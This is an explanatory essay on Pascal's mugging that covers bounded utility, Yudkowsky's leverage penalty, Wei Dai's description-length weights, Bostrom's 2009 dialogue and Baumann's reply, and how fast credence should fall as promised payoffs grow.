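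The same formula reduces the value of the future. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future people. Counted one by one, they matter a million times as much as 10^10 people, which is somewhat more than are alive today, but according to u they matter only about 100 times as much. Suppose a project lowers the chance of losing this future by one in a million. Counted one by one, this is worth 10^10 lives. According to u, it is worth about as much as saving one million people for certain, which is still a great deal but 10,000 times less.

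A different K changes both results:

| K | Refuses offers costing one life if their chance is below about | 10^16 lives count for how many times as much as 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 10^−8 | 1.01 |
| 10^12 | 10^−12 | 101 |
| 10^16 | 10^−16 | 500,000 |
| 10^20 | 10^−20 | 999,900 |

If an agent wants a vast future to count at nearly full weight, it must set the upper limit on value, K, well above the number of people in that future. It then has to take seriously any offer with a probability above 1/K.

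### Where to put the limit

Critics call any particular limit arbitrary, because nothing about lives themselves suggests a trillion rather than a quadrillion. A partial answer is that you can check K against your own preferences. In the example, saving K lives for certain is worth 0.5, and a coin toss between saving no one and saving any larger number is worth less than that. K is the number of lives at which you would stop accepting such coin tosses, however large the prize. Most people would have trouble naming that number, but they would have similar trouble saying exactly how much risk they would accept for a larger salary, and nobody concludes from this that they should be willing to bet everything.

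The more serious difficulty is that some muggings still succeed if the limit is high. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post stated the general rule that if the values you assign to outcomes differ by a factor of X, you can become a fanatic about scenarios with a probability of 1/X. With K = 10^20, you would let 100,000 people die for a chance of about one in 10^15 of saving a vast enough number of people. Another commenter replied that perhaps we should correct the feeling that this is silly.

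How much this matters depends on how improbable the mugger is. An AI that uses the complexity penalty and needs 1,000 bits to describe him gives him a prior of about 10^−301. A K of 10^20 easily protects it and still lets it give a future of 10^16 lives almost full weight. A person has no such calculation, and she may doubt that her chance of being wrong about anything is ever as low as 1 in 10^20. To be safe she would need a lower limit, and lowering it reduces the weight she gives to the future.

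### Indifference between enormous tragedies

Yudkowsky's main objection in *Trust in Bayes* was that a bound is "the wrong morality". At some point, he wrote, a bounded agent would take a 50% chance of a decillion (10^33) units of fun over a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units. The function u makes this choice if we measure fun on the same scale as lives. It values a decillion at 1 − 10^−21, so it ranks the decillion higher unless the two chances differ by less than about 5 × 10^−22.

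The results look worse when the formula measures deaths. Reducing a tragedy from 3↑↑↑3 deaths to 10^16 improves the score by about 0.0001, the same as saving 100 million people when no one else would die. The limit also makes the agent reckless when things are already very bad. Suppose it must choose between 10^16 certain deaths and a gamble with a 99.98% chance of 3↑↑↑3 deaths and a 0.02% chance of none. It takes the gamble, which scores about −0.9998, over the certain deaths, which score −0.9999.

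Commenters under *Trust in Bayes* pointed out that a bounded function doesn't need a maximum. A person whose utility is 1 − e^(−fun) always prefers more fun to less, and the bound affects only how much risk she will take to get more. By the same reasoning, the agent in the example thinks 3↑↑↑3 deaths are worse than 10^16, and would always prevent the additional deaths if it could do so without giving anything up. But it won't give up much probability of averting the smaller disaster to prevent them.

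A defender of the upper limit can add that Yudkowsky's example is a milder form of the mugger's offer. Anyone who rejects the bounded agent's choice there has to accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. If she keeps making such trades, she ends up with almost no chance of an unimaginable prize. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later built a general paradox from this conflict. The gamble with 3↑↑↑3 deaths is harder to defend, because there the bounded agent is the one chasing a tiny chance.

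Another problem is which lives should count towards the limit. If u measures everyone who exists, the value of saving people here depends on how many people live elsewhere. If 10^16 people live in other galaxies, the survival of 10^10 people on Earth adds only about 10^−10 to the total, 100 million times less than if the rest of the universe were empty. If u measures only the lives at stake in a given decision, this doesn't happen, but the value of a rescue depends on how it is divided into decisions. Saving a trillion people at once is worth 1/2, whereas saving them in two equal groups is worth 1/3 each time, or 2/3 in all.

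Finally, you might be wrong to have a limit at all. One reader of Yudkowsky's post on McGee, who wasn't certain that his own utility function was bounded, asked whether he should simply assume that it wasn't, since more would be at stake if so. Suppose you are 99% confident in u and 1% confident that every life counts equally, and you average the two, weighting each by your confidence. The average is unbounded, because 1% of an unlimited quantity is unlimited. The best reply is probably to refuse to average them this way, because the two views measure value on different scales and nothing determines how many units of one equal a unit of the other. Even if you did average them, the result would give no advice, not even to pay the mugger, if de Blanc's result applies to what you care about.

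### Lives that are exact duplicates

In the 2007 thread, Nick Tarleton reported Michael Vassar's suggestion of a limit that looks less arbitrary, under which any number of identical lives would have the same value as one. There are only finitely many ways for a human life to go, so nobody could threaten 3↑↑↑↑3 different human beings. Another commenter imagined a universe that repeats forever, so that each event happens infinitely many times. He thought the repetition would not change how much our decisions matter, and that a repeated life might therefore add no value.

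This limit is very high. A complete record of any human life would surely fit into 10^30 bits, so there are at most 2^(10^30) different lives. This is far below 3↑↑↑↑3, and it is enough to make the sums converge if only human lives have value. But it doesn't stop the mugging, because the mugger can name a number within the limit. A claim that 2^(10^30) lives are at stake, with a prior of 2^−1,000,000, still gives an expected 2^(10^30 − 1,000,000) lives. The proposal doesn't reduce the value of a future with 10^16 people, since they would all be different from each other.

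The view that duplicate lives don't count also has a moral problem, because if someone tortures two exact copies of a person, it is hard to believe that the second one's pain doesn't matter. And the mugger doesn't have to threaten human beings. One commenter suggested a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Tarleton recommended restating the threat as 3↑↑↑↑3 units of whatever you consider bad, so that it doesn't matter whether any lives are duplicates.

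Another participant, Wei Dai, proposed giving each person a weight that falls with the number of bits needed to describe her universe and pick her out within it. The weights of all the people in one universe can't add up to more than that universe's prior probability, so a large population can't outweigh a low prior. Yudkowsky asked whether his life was losing value as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate, and whether he could make it more valuable by building a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai answered that expansion reduces everyone's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change any choices. He thought the arrow was a bigger problem, but noted that it would raise the weight of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost as much. There would still be a reason to save the people near the arrow before people elsewhere.

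## The reply that large payoffs deserve smaller probabilities

An upper limit on value reduces how much an agent cares about the mugger's victims. Someone who thinks that every life counts equally can instead argue that the mugger's claim becomes less probable as the number of victims in it rises. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal tried a formula of this kind, but his only reason for it was that it let him keep his wallet. The reply needs a better justification, and the most obvious candidate is mistaken.

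### Terrible outcomes are not improbable because they are terrible

One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* described how he would react to someone who demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill people if he refused. He would worry about a threat to one person, and very slightly less about a threat to ten. A threat to a thousand would worry him about a tenth as much as a threat to one, and he would ignore a threat to a million. If his worry is proportional to the expected number of deaths, he thinks the threat to a thousand is about 10,000 times less likely to be real than the threat to one. He concluded that, past some threshold, the probability falls faster than the harm rises. The philosopher Peter Baumann later gave a related answer to Bostrom's version of the story.

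Yudkowsky replied with the example of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, who had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that an outcome as bad as the death of everyone on Earth must be improbable. The answer depended on how atomic nuclei behave at very high temperatures, which is the same whether or not anyone dies. He added that physics doesn't stop small events from having enormous effects, as the first self-copying molecule in the Earth's oceans did.

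The commenter's instinct about criminals is still sound. Very few people can kill a million others, and anyone who can would probably ask for more than $5,000. But these facts are about humans and their weapons, so they give no reason to extend the curve to a being who runs our universe on a computer. If he has unlimited computing power, he can kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people as easily as ten.

### Hanson's argument from control

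In the same thread, Robin Hanson suggested assuming that states of the world with many victims are only weakly correlated with what any random person claims to control. He thought this more promising than giving such states a low prior, as others had been proposing. Yudkowsky at first read it as another arbitrary penalty on harm. When Michael Vassar, another participant, called it "fairly trivially provable", Yudkowsky looked for a reason and saw the point.

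Suppose a world contains N people and one of them decides whether all the others live. Someone picked at random from that world has a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. No arrangement of the world can raise that chance much, because N people can't each have sole control over all the others. The mugger's offer implies that you are the person in control. If you know only that you are somebody in such a world, your probability of being that person should be 1/N.

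Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty, and in *Pascal's Muggle* he extended it to shared control. Suppose we call people responsible for a decision only if at most ten of them made it, and that at most ten such decisions determine any one person's fate. Then at most 10 × 10 = 100 people are responsible for what happens to each person. In a population of M, there are at most 100M pairs consisting of a responsible person and someone she affects. Anyone responsible for X people appears in X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100M/X such people. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/X. Multiplying this by the X lives at stake gives at most 100 expected lives, however large X is.

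This penalty applies only to your claim to control the outcome, so it doesn't make disasters themselves improbable. The hypothesis that an asteroid will kill everyone on Earth incurs no penalty if nobody can deflect it. The penalty does apply to the atomic physicists, but they could easily overcome it. Suppose that fifty of them, out of more than two billion people, were in a position to destroy the atmosphere. The prior probability that a random person was one of the fifty was about 1 in 50 million, a penalty of about 26 bits, and the work on his desk gave each of them enough evidence to outweigh that.

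### Pigs, a giant mind and victims who know

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's argument went to the root of the problem and asked for objections. One commenter had the mugger threaten to create a factory farm of 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs in another universe. You know that you are not a pig. If pigs are not among the beings you might have been, your position is not a one-in-3↑↑↑↑↑3 coincidence, so the penalty no longer applies even though the threat still involves the same suffering.

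The example works because the number of beings who matter morally can differ from the number of beings you might have turned out to be. Another commenter proposed a limit on how much the two could differ. He argued that if a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people is at most a million times less probable than a world with as many pigs, then the pigs could raise the expected stake only about a millionfold. It is hard to see why this would work. The probability is lower in the human case because you would have to be the one person in control, and nothing in the world of pigs corresponds to that. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note, gives the general objection that the penalty requires moral worth to go with agency, since otherwise someone can construct hypotheses full of beings who can suffer but not act.

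A threat against the single giant mind, which avoids the discount on duplicate lives, also avoids the penalty, because the penalty depends on the number of victims and there is only one. The commenter who raised this wondered whether you should then expect to be a figment inside the giant mind. That would bring the penalty back, but only on a rather special view of where minds can exist.

The third counterexample is the most awkward for Yudkowsky's original project. The mugger says that he will inform each of his victims that they are victims. You have received no such message, so if his story is true, you must be the person with the five dollars. Yudkowsky had tried to forestall this by pointing out that nearly everyone is still a victim in any world where somebody has such power. A critic answered that Solomonoff induction counts only the program's length, and a program that generates this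 story and then picks out the one person without a message is much shorter than 10^50 bits. Its prior is therefore above 2^−(10^50), which is far too high to offset 3↑↑↑↑3.

The penalty requires an extra rule that divides a world's probability among everyone in it. Philosophers call this kind of rule the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your world. The critic noted that this would also commit the machine to the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. On that argument, an enormous future for humanity is less probable than it looks, because if humanity had one, you would be surprisingly early in its history.

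### Wei Dai's alternative

Wei Dai's weights, which discount each person by the number of bits needed to locate them, penalize value instead of probability. This handles the pigs, because each pig also gets a weight and the total is capped. It also handles the victims who know that they are victims, since a message doesn't change their total weight. The giant mind is still a problem unless the value of a single mind is also limited.

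Dai had reasons for the weights besides their usefulness against muggers. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches of unequal weight, and people who accept this already care more about what happens in the heavier branches. A rock can also be interpreted as a mind if the interpretation is complicated enough, and Dai asked why we ignore minds in rocks if not because of that complexity. He also argued that people who didn't know who they would turn out to be would want each person to count in proportion to the chance of turning out to be that person.

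Bostrom, who had joined the thread, raised a difficulty about a simple universe with two very similar observers. Each has a 1/2 probability of being you, yet each should surely count as one whole person. Dai replied that worlds with more observers should get more probability. If one world has a single observer and another has two, and they are otherwise equally likely, you should think it twice as probable that you are in the second.

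This is the self-indication assumption. Dai thought the weights limited its effect, since even infinitely many observers couldn't have more combined weight than their universe. He warned that it is easy to apply the weights twice, once to the probability and again to the value. To avoid this, he preferred to ask what everyone in his position should do rather than which world he was in.

### Disbelief when the sky opens

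Yudkowsky returned to the leverage penalty in 2013 with a new problem. He imagined "Pascal's Muggle", named after J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magic, who wouldn't believe in a miracle even if she saw one. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and she refuses because she puts her chance of ever doing so much good at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to show everyone in the street an image of himself at a keyboard, with a green button that will save the googolplex lives. She still refuses to give him the five dollars.

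Her arithmetic is correct. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, she needs about a googol bits of evidence, and her senses can't deliver that many. It is always more likely that her neurons have randomly rearranged themselves to fake the experience. She is willing to believe that the mugger runs the universe, but nothing he shows her can convince her that he will save a googolplex people if she pays, so in practice her prior works like a probability of zero.

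A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute finds some simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create a googolplex people. Human beings alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so their choices would affect a googolplex lives. She therefore rejects the equations. This is worse than losing a chance to help the mugger's victims, because the penalty now leads her to reject ordinary physics on the grounds that it would make us too important.

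Yudkowsky went on to show that the penalty is harmless for a universe of the size we observe. He assumed that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, a figure he chose for convenience and not as a careful estimate. About 10^11 people have lived so far, for at most a century or so each. The prior for being one of the few who settle the fate of all that life is roughly

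(10^11 × 10) / 10^80 = 10^−68

where the factor of ten allows for the several decisions that might settle each life. That is about 226 bits. Human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so a look around the room can easily supply 226 bits, provided that the room looks like a place where only an early human being would be. A person who uses the leverage penalty can therefore conclude that she is an Earthling and that Earthlings matter a great deal.

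According to Yudkowsky, the penalty requires your experiences to be at least as rare as your influence is large before you believe the mugger. Experiences can be that rare when 10^80 lives are at stake, but not when 3↑↑↑3 are, because so many people would then exist that almost everyone who had the experience of meeting a truthful mugger would be hallucinating.

### Importance that follows the evidence

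When Yudkowsky applied Bayes' rule to the Muggle's situation, he found that she should pay after all. Let her start with a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3) that she can save 3↑↑↑3 people. She thought it less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the sky would open that morning, so the sight of it multiplies her probability by at least 10^9. The expected number of lives saved is then

(10^9 / 3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10^9

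Saving an expected billion lives is worth five dollars. If the mugger had said 3↑↑↑4, the expected number would still have been a billion, because the smaller probability cancels out the larger number he names. The expected value of his offer is therefore proportional to the strength of the evidence for it.

Yudkowsky found this a bit suspicious and called it overly clever. The Muggle behaves sensibly, but she pays while believing there is practically no chance that paying will help anyone. He thought he would react to the open sky by deciding that his prior had been wrong. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs almost never sees strong evidence for something she gave a probability of 10^−100, so if she does, she should question how she arrived at that figure instead of mechanically updating it.

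The mugger can exploit this by asking you to imagine the sky opening. If you admit that you would then take him seriously, he can say that you must already give his story a decent probability. Yudkowsky rejected this. He argued that a person with limited computing power can give a theorem a probability of 50% and then raise it to 91% when somebody shows her a lemma that implies it. He thought that she can revise a prior in the same way, but only if she actually sees the evidence.

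The leverage penalty also has to be combined with the complexity penalty. If it is the only penalty, the mugger's offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people has an expected value of one life for five dollars, which many people would consider a bargain. Someone could even ask him to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and the expected value would still be one life. The sum over hypotheses diverges too, because for every n there is a hypothesis on which you can save n people, and each adds 1/n × n = 1, as in the St. Petersburg game. If the complexity penalty also reduces each term, the sum is finite.

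Yudkowsky asked what kind of reality would make both penalties correct, and he could think of only one. In it, every universe that a program can generate exists. Each universe has an amount of reality that halves with every additional bit in its program, and everything in the universe shares that amount. These amounts are close to Dai's weights. Yudkowsky called the shared quantity "magical reality fluid" to make clear that he was confused about it, and he described the problem as wide open. He also worried that the proposal might have crazy implications for questions about which observer you are.

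### The critics of 2017

In December 2017 a critic argued that nobody who refuses the mugger really believes the odds are as long as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Suppose that after the sky opens, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some other unlikely claim is also true, and that you can bet on this claim with a third person. Most people would think they had learned something, and would take the bet at good enough odds. But someone who gave the mugger's story a probability of 10^9/(3↑↑↑3) would ignore the tip.

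The critic also rejected Yudkowsky's distinction between real and imagined evidence. Suppose you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth if the sky opened, and you think the chance that the sky will open in this way is 10^−12. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that he is telling the truth is already at least

10^−3 × 10^−12 = 10^−15

Limited computing power is no excuse, because you have just done the calculation, and in Yudkowsky's own analogy thinking of the lemma is enough. His defender would have to say that seeing the sky open should not bring the probability anywhere near 1 in 1,000, which returns her to the Muggle's position. The critic concluded that people refuse the mugger because their utility functions are bounded, and that Yudkowsky's uneasiness about paying for a chance of 10^9/(3↑↑↑3) showed that his was bounded too.

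Two days later, another critic called the leverage penalty a crude hack and proposed a policy instead. Under this policy, you would refuse the mugger if he only has a story, since paying invites more muggers, but pay if the sky opens, because nobody would go to that much trouble to cheat you out of five dollars. This explains well what most of us would do, but without a leverage penalty it faces the usual objection to such policies, that ordinary harms are negligible next to a small chance of 3↑↑↑3 deaths.

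*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a follow-up by the first critic, questions whether the penalty solves the problem even if its assumptions are granted. Suppose you are choosing a policy for every copy of yourself that exists, and let N be 3↑↑↑3.

- In one world there are N copies of you. The mugger approaches only one of them, is telling the truth, and kills the rest if she refuses. This world favours paying.
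- In a much more probable world there are N copies of you and no being with powers, but liars approach some of the copies. If you pay, a vast number of copies lose five dollars for nothing, so this world favours refusing, and it outweighs the first.
- In a third world there are N² copies, and honest muggers approach N of them, each with power over N others. Paying now saves so many lives that this world outweighs the second.
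- A world with N² copies and only liars outweighs that one, and so on.

The result is like the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on how you group the terms but has no value. The argument for the leverage penalty gives no reason to expect the total population to be finite, so it doesn't justify stopping at a world full of liars, however convenient that is.

Weights like Dai's would avoid this, as the follow-up acknowledges. If everything that exists has a total weight of 1 and you have a weight of 10^−100, no mugger can control more than 10^100 times your weight. If you give his story a probability well below 10^−100, you can refuse. But such weights may not exist in nature. If they exist only in your preferences, it is hard to see why you should care less about an experience because it happens in a place that takes longer to describe.

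### Dogmatic priors

Philosophers sometimes criticize a prior as dogmatic if it makes the probability of a huge impact fall in proportion to the impact's size. Critics say that someone who adopts such a prior is certain that the mugger is lying only because she dislikes the consequences of believing him, and that she should form her beliefs before deciding what to do.

One later defence compares dogmatism with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable to begin with, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, and we couldn't learn anything else from experience either if we started with such priors. We can predict another head only if we assume beforehand that the world probably follows simple rules. We can't justify this assumption by experience without arguing in a circle, so we accept it because we need it to learn.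 On this view, we can similarly accept a dogmatic prior because we need it to make decisions.

A person with a dogmatic prior can still act on ordinary long shots. In a close election among N people, a vote has about a 1/N chance of changing the result, which affects about N people, so it can be worth casting. She will also consider any positive reason to think that an act has a small chance of an enormous effect, but she doesn't count being unable to rule out the effect as such a reason.

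A reader of this defence pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Occam's razor. A rule that favours simple hypotheses but makes an exception for one complicated hypothesis would let us learn from experience about as well as the razor does. Usefulness alone therefore doesn't favour the razor over nearly identical rules, and it can't single out one rate at which probabilities should fall. Hanson's argument does single out a rate, which makes it a better foundation for the prior than usefulness, but only if you accept the self-sampling assumption. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base the prior on ordinary experience of how much good people's actions do.

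### What the penalty implies for existential risk

Yudkowsky denied that the leverage penalty counts against working on existential risk. He argued that almost all the improbability of having so much influence lies in being an Earthling at this point in history. Suppose that 10^4 people in history contribute substantially to a project that saves the future. A random one of the 10^11 people who have lived has a one in 10^7 chance of being among them. Believing that you are one of them therefore takes about 23 more bits of evidence, which the experience of making a donation can supply. Someone who refuses to donate because nobody could be so influential should, by the same standard, doubt that she lives on Earth in this century.

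He also allowed for the possibility that we are in a simulation. If future civilisations run 10^20 simulations of a life like yours for every time somebody really lives it, your probable influence is 10^20 times smaller. That still leaves 10^60 of the 10^80 centuries of life.

This argument has a gap, because looking around the room can show that you are one of the first 10^11 humans but not that 10^80 centuries of life will follow. Someone on an Earth that was about to end would see the same room. By the self-sampling assumption, you are about 10^69 times less likely to find yourself among the first 10^11 people if the long future happens than if it doesn't. The 226 bits don't offset this, because they fit both possibilities equally well. This is Carter's Doomsday Argument, which the critic in the 2007 thread had said would come with the penalty.

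The self-indication assumption would cancel this effect by making a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it, but it would cancel the penalty on the mugger's claim in the same way. Somebody who wants to be sceptical of the mugger but not of humanity's future needs a reason to treat them differently. The size of the numbers isn't one, because the penalty is proportional at every size.

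If we accept the penalty in full, the expected size of the future shrinks a great deal but doesn't vanish. Suppose you thought a long future and an early end equally probable before considering your own place in history. Afterwards the long future has a probability of about 10^−69. Multiplying that by 10^80 centuries of life gives about 10^11, still more than ten times the number of people alive today. A future of a googolplex lives would give the same result at the same initial odds.

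## Bostrom's 2009 dialogue and Baumann's answer

Yudkowsky's puzzle concerns a machine that calculates its own probabilities. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, a three-page dialogue in the July 2009 issue of *Analysis*, a man states his probability out loud, and the mugger then chooses an offer large enough to outweigh it.

### The mugger's offers

The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring double the money to Pascal's house the next day. Pascal declines, and declines again when offered ten times the money. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet.

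At those odds, Pascal would get back 20 livres on average for his 10. He still refuses, because his estimate was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the man much less likely to bring 20,000, and doubts that he even has that much. This is a good answer. The new promise is 200 times as large, and Pascal is right to refuse it if his confidence falls by more than half, from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 2,000.

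The mugger then stops offering money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures utility in happy days of life, and he claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10^−15). The mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal thinks the second part would not be much of a stretch if the first were true, and says one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16).

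The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair deal, with an expected gain of zero. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10^18, which is about 200,000 times the present age of the universe. Pascal's expected gain is

(10^−16 × 10^18) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal admits he can't find a flaw in the mathematics. He says critics of his wager have made him wonder whether he is confused about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

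### What Pascal concedes

Before he loses his wallet, Pascal has granted the mugger five things:

- His utility function is unbounded.
- The value of happy days is proportional to their number, so 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000.
- He is not averse to risk.
- He doesn't discount the future, so a happy day in a million years counts as much as one tomorrow.
- He has a single credence, or degree of belief, that the mugger will keep his promise, and he states it before he knows what the promise is.

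The mugger remarks that he doesn't strictly need to know Pascal's views on risk and discounting. He is right, because different views would mostly change how much he has to offer. Suppose Pascal valued n days at only √n. The offer of 10^18 days would then be worth 10^9 units, or 10^−7 after multiplying by his credence of 10^−16, and he would keep the wallet. But he would hand it over for a promise of more than 10^32 days.

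Discounting limits what extra days can be worth. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless happy life is worth about 100 years of happiness now, or 36,500 days, and a 10^−16 chance of that is worth almost nothing. The mugger would have to offer more intense happiness instead of a longer life, which he could do, since he claims he can supply any finite amount of utility. But his argument requires Pascal's utility function to be unbounded. If no outcome could be worth more than 10^16 days to Pascal, no promise could repay him for the wallet at his stated credence.

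Branwen notes that one attraction of expected value is the law of large numbers, which means that someone who takes many good bets will end up with about what he expected. That doesn't help Pascal with his expected gain of 99 days. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if you owned all the money in the world and spent it on offers like this at $10 each, each with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success, you would have a 94% chance of running out of money before one succeeded.

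Another commenter pointed out that even this is too generous, because it treats each offer as an independent draw. Nearly all of Pascal's doubt is about whether anyone has such powers, and if nobody does, he could accept offers forever and never receive a happy day. None of this refutes someone who thinks that one chance in 10^16 of 10^18 days is worth 100 days whether or not the bet can be repeated, but it removes one of the usual reasons for thinking so.

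### How the dialogue differs from the 2007 post

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* has a threat where Bostrom has a reward, so a policy of refusing blackmail is no help to Pascal. The beneficiary is also different. Bostrom's mugger mainly offers happy days to Pascal himself and not to a crowd of strangers, so the leverage penalty doesn't obviously apply. (The mugger does add that the foreign currency would help a very large number of orphans in the Seventh Dimension.)

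The dialogue has no AI, no simulated universe and no up-arrows. Readers can follow every step without knowing about Solomonoff induction, which probably explains why philosophers took it up. But its figure of 10^18 days is tiny by Yudkowsky's standards, as he complained in *Pascal's Muggle*. He was willing to give a random person a probability below 1 in 10^18 of being a "Matrix Lord", his name for a being who runs our universe as a simulation. A complexity penalty that can offset a googol lives can also offset 10^18 days.

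This complaint is correct about the number but less damaging to the structure of the argument. Bostrom's mugger arrives at 10^18 by asking for Pascal's credence and then naming a figure 100 times larger than Pascal's odds against him. If Pascal had said one in a googol, the mugger could have offered 10^102 days. That wouldn't work on an agent with a complexity penalty, but even 10^18 is enough to work on a person who has no formula and makes up a credence when asked.

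### Baumann's reply

Baumann's (2009) *Counting on numbers*, a short reply in the same volume of *Analysis*, starts with some games. In the first, you name a number, then I name one, and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In the next game, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This looks more complicated, but I still win whenever m is greater than n.

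The mugging turns this into a choice of whether to hand something over for a probability p of gaining utility m. If you have to state p before I state m, you have gone first again. In the dialogue, Pascal's n is 10^16 and the mugger's m is 10^18.

Baumann therefore rejects as "extremely implausible" the step where Pascal states a credence that doesn't depend on the size of the promise. Someone who promises you $10 is more likely to pay than someone who promises you $1,000, and in general the more a stranger promises, the less you should believe him. Baumann points out in a footnote that Bostrom's Pascal says this about the 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object.

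A later forum post, *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, puts the same criticism in logical terms. The mugger relies on the claim that for every probability P above zero, some payoff X is large enough that P × X exceeds the price. This is true but doesn't help him, because P depends on X. He needs a particular X for which P(X) × X exceeds the price, and whether one exists depends on how fast P(X) falls as X grows.

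For Bostrom's Pascal, who would give up one happy day, the condition is easy to state. He can refuse every offer if his credence in a promise of m days is always below 1/m. A credence that merely falls isn't enough. Here are three rules, each starting from 10^−10 for a promise of a single day, with the expected number of happy days that each gives:

| Days promised | Credence 10^−10/√m | Credence 10^−10/m | Credence 10^−10/m² |
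|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^−5 | 10^−10 | 10^−20 |
| 10^18 | 0.1 | 10^−10 | 10^−28 |
| 10^30 | 100,000 | 10^−10 | 10^−40 |

A person who follows the square-root rule becomes more sceptical whenever the offer grows, as Baumann recommends. He turns down Bostrom's mugger, but he would hand over his wallet for any offer above 10^20 days.

### Why magic is different from money

A fast drop in credence is easy to justify for promises of money. Few people have 20,000 livres, fewer have 20 million, and nobody has more than the world's total wealth. Anyone who promises more than that is lying or mistaken, so the credence falls to almost nothing at a figure we could roughly estimate.

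*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that there is no such figure for magic. The mugger would use the same powers to deliver a thousand days of life or 10^18. Whether Pascal should believe him depends on whether he has those powers, and little on the size of the promise.

A commenter replied that if you give a probability of 1 in 10^30 to the claim that the mugger has magic powers and will deliver on any promise, and he then promises to do an easy card trick, you would think him about 80% likely to deliver. The commenter concluded that a credence about "any promise" is a spread of credences over all the promises he might make, and that you should revise it when you hear which one he has made. If the promise includes an astronomically large number, the revised probability should be small enough to cancel it.

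The card trick shows that Pascal can be far more confident that the mugger will keep a small promise than that he will keep every promise. But Pascal's credence in a large promise can't be lower than his credence that the mugger will keep them all, because a mugger who would keep any promise would keep a promise of 10^18 days. If Pascal gives any positive probability to a mugger who has unlimited power and always keeps his word, his credence in each promise must be at least that high.

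The floor can move once Pascal hears the offer, because the offer is evidence too. Starting from a probability of 10^−16, he can justify refusing 10^18 days only if he thinks liars are at least 100 times more likely than genuine magicians to make that offer. For 10^30 days the ratio must be at least 10^14, and it has to keep growing in proportion to the promise. Liars do have a reason to name large numbers. But if a being can hand out happy days without giving anything up, it is hard to see why multiplying the number by a trillion should make him a trillion times less likely to offer it.

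Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal refuse to give a probability before he hears the offer, as Baumann would advise. He says that he can give one for a particular reward but not for whatever reward the mugger might think of. Their mugger replies that Pascal can have a credence now even if he lowers it after hearing the offer, and that everything possible should have a probability above zero. Pascal eventually admits that refusing to answer has no independent justification, and that it would make him wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

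In notes dated December 2009, Branwen tried to supply the justification he found missing from Baumann's paper. He argued that no one can form a credence in "any promise". The mugger might promise that a certain computer program will eventually halt, and no general method can determine whether every program halts. Even if the mugger promised only whole numbers of days, there would be infinitely many possible offers, and Branwen thought their probabilities could not add up to a sensible total if each was above zero.

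The second argument is mistaken. The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all above zero and add up to 1, and Hiller and Hasan's Pascal uses this series to guess how many days the mugger will promise. Branwen's argument only rules out giving every whole number the same probability. The argument about programs is better, but Pascal could avoid it by restricting the question to days of happy life. He also doesn't need an exact answer, since the mugger can work with any lower bound above zero.

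### How fast the credence should fall

Branwen saw that rejecting a credence set in advance doesn't explain how fast credence should fall as the promised reward grows, and compared three possible rates. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger only has to keep raising his offer. If it falls faster, Branwen thought, the mugger can split one large offer into many small ones. He asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, each time promising a proportionally smaller reward that the victim finds much easier to believe. Branwen concluded that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the promise, because then it makes no difference how the mugger divides the total.

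Splitting an offer into smaller ones can change Pascal's decision. Suppose his credence in a promise of m days is 0.1/m. The mugger asks for one day's worth of livres and promises 1,000 days. The expected return is 0.1 days, so Pascal refuses. The mugger then makes 100 offers, each asking for a hundredth of a day's worth and promising 10 days. Pascal gives each promise a credence of 0.01, so each offer has an expected return of 0.1 days, ten times its price. He accepts them all, paying the same total for the same 1,000 promised days as in the offer he refused.

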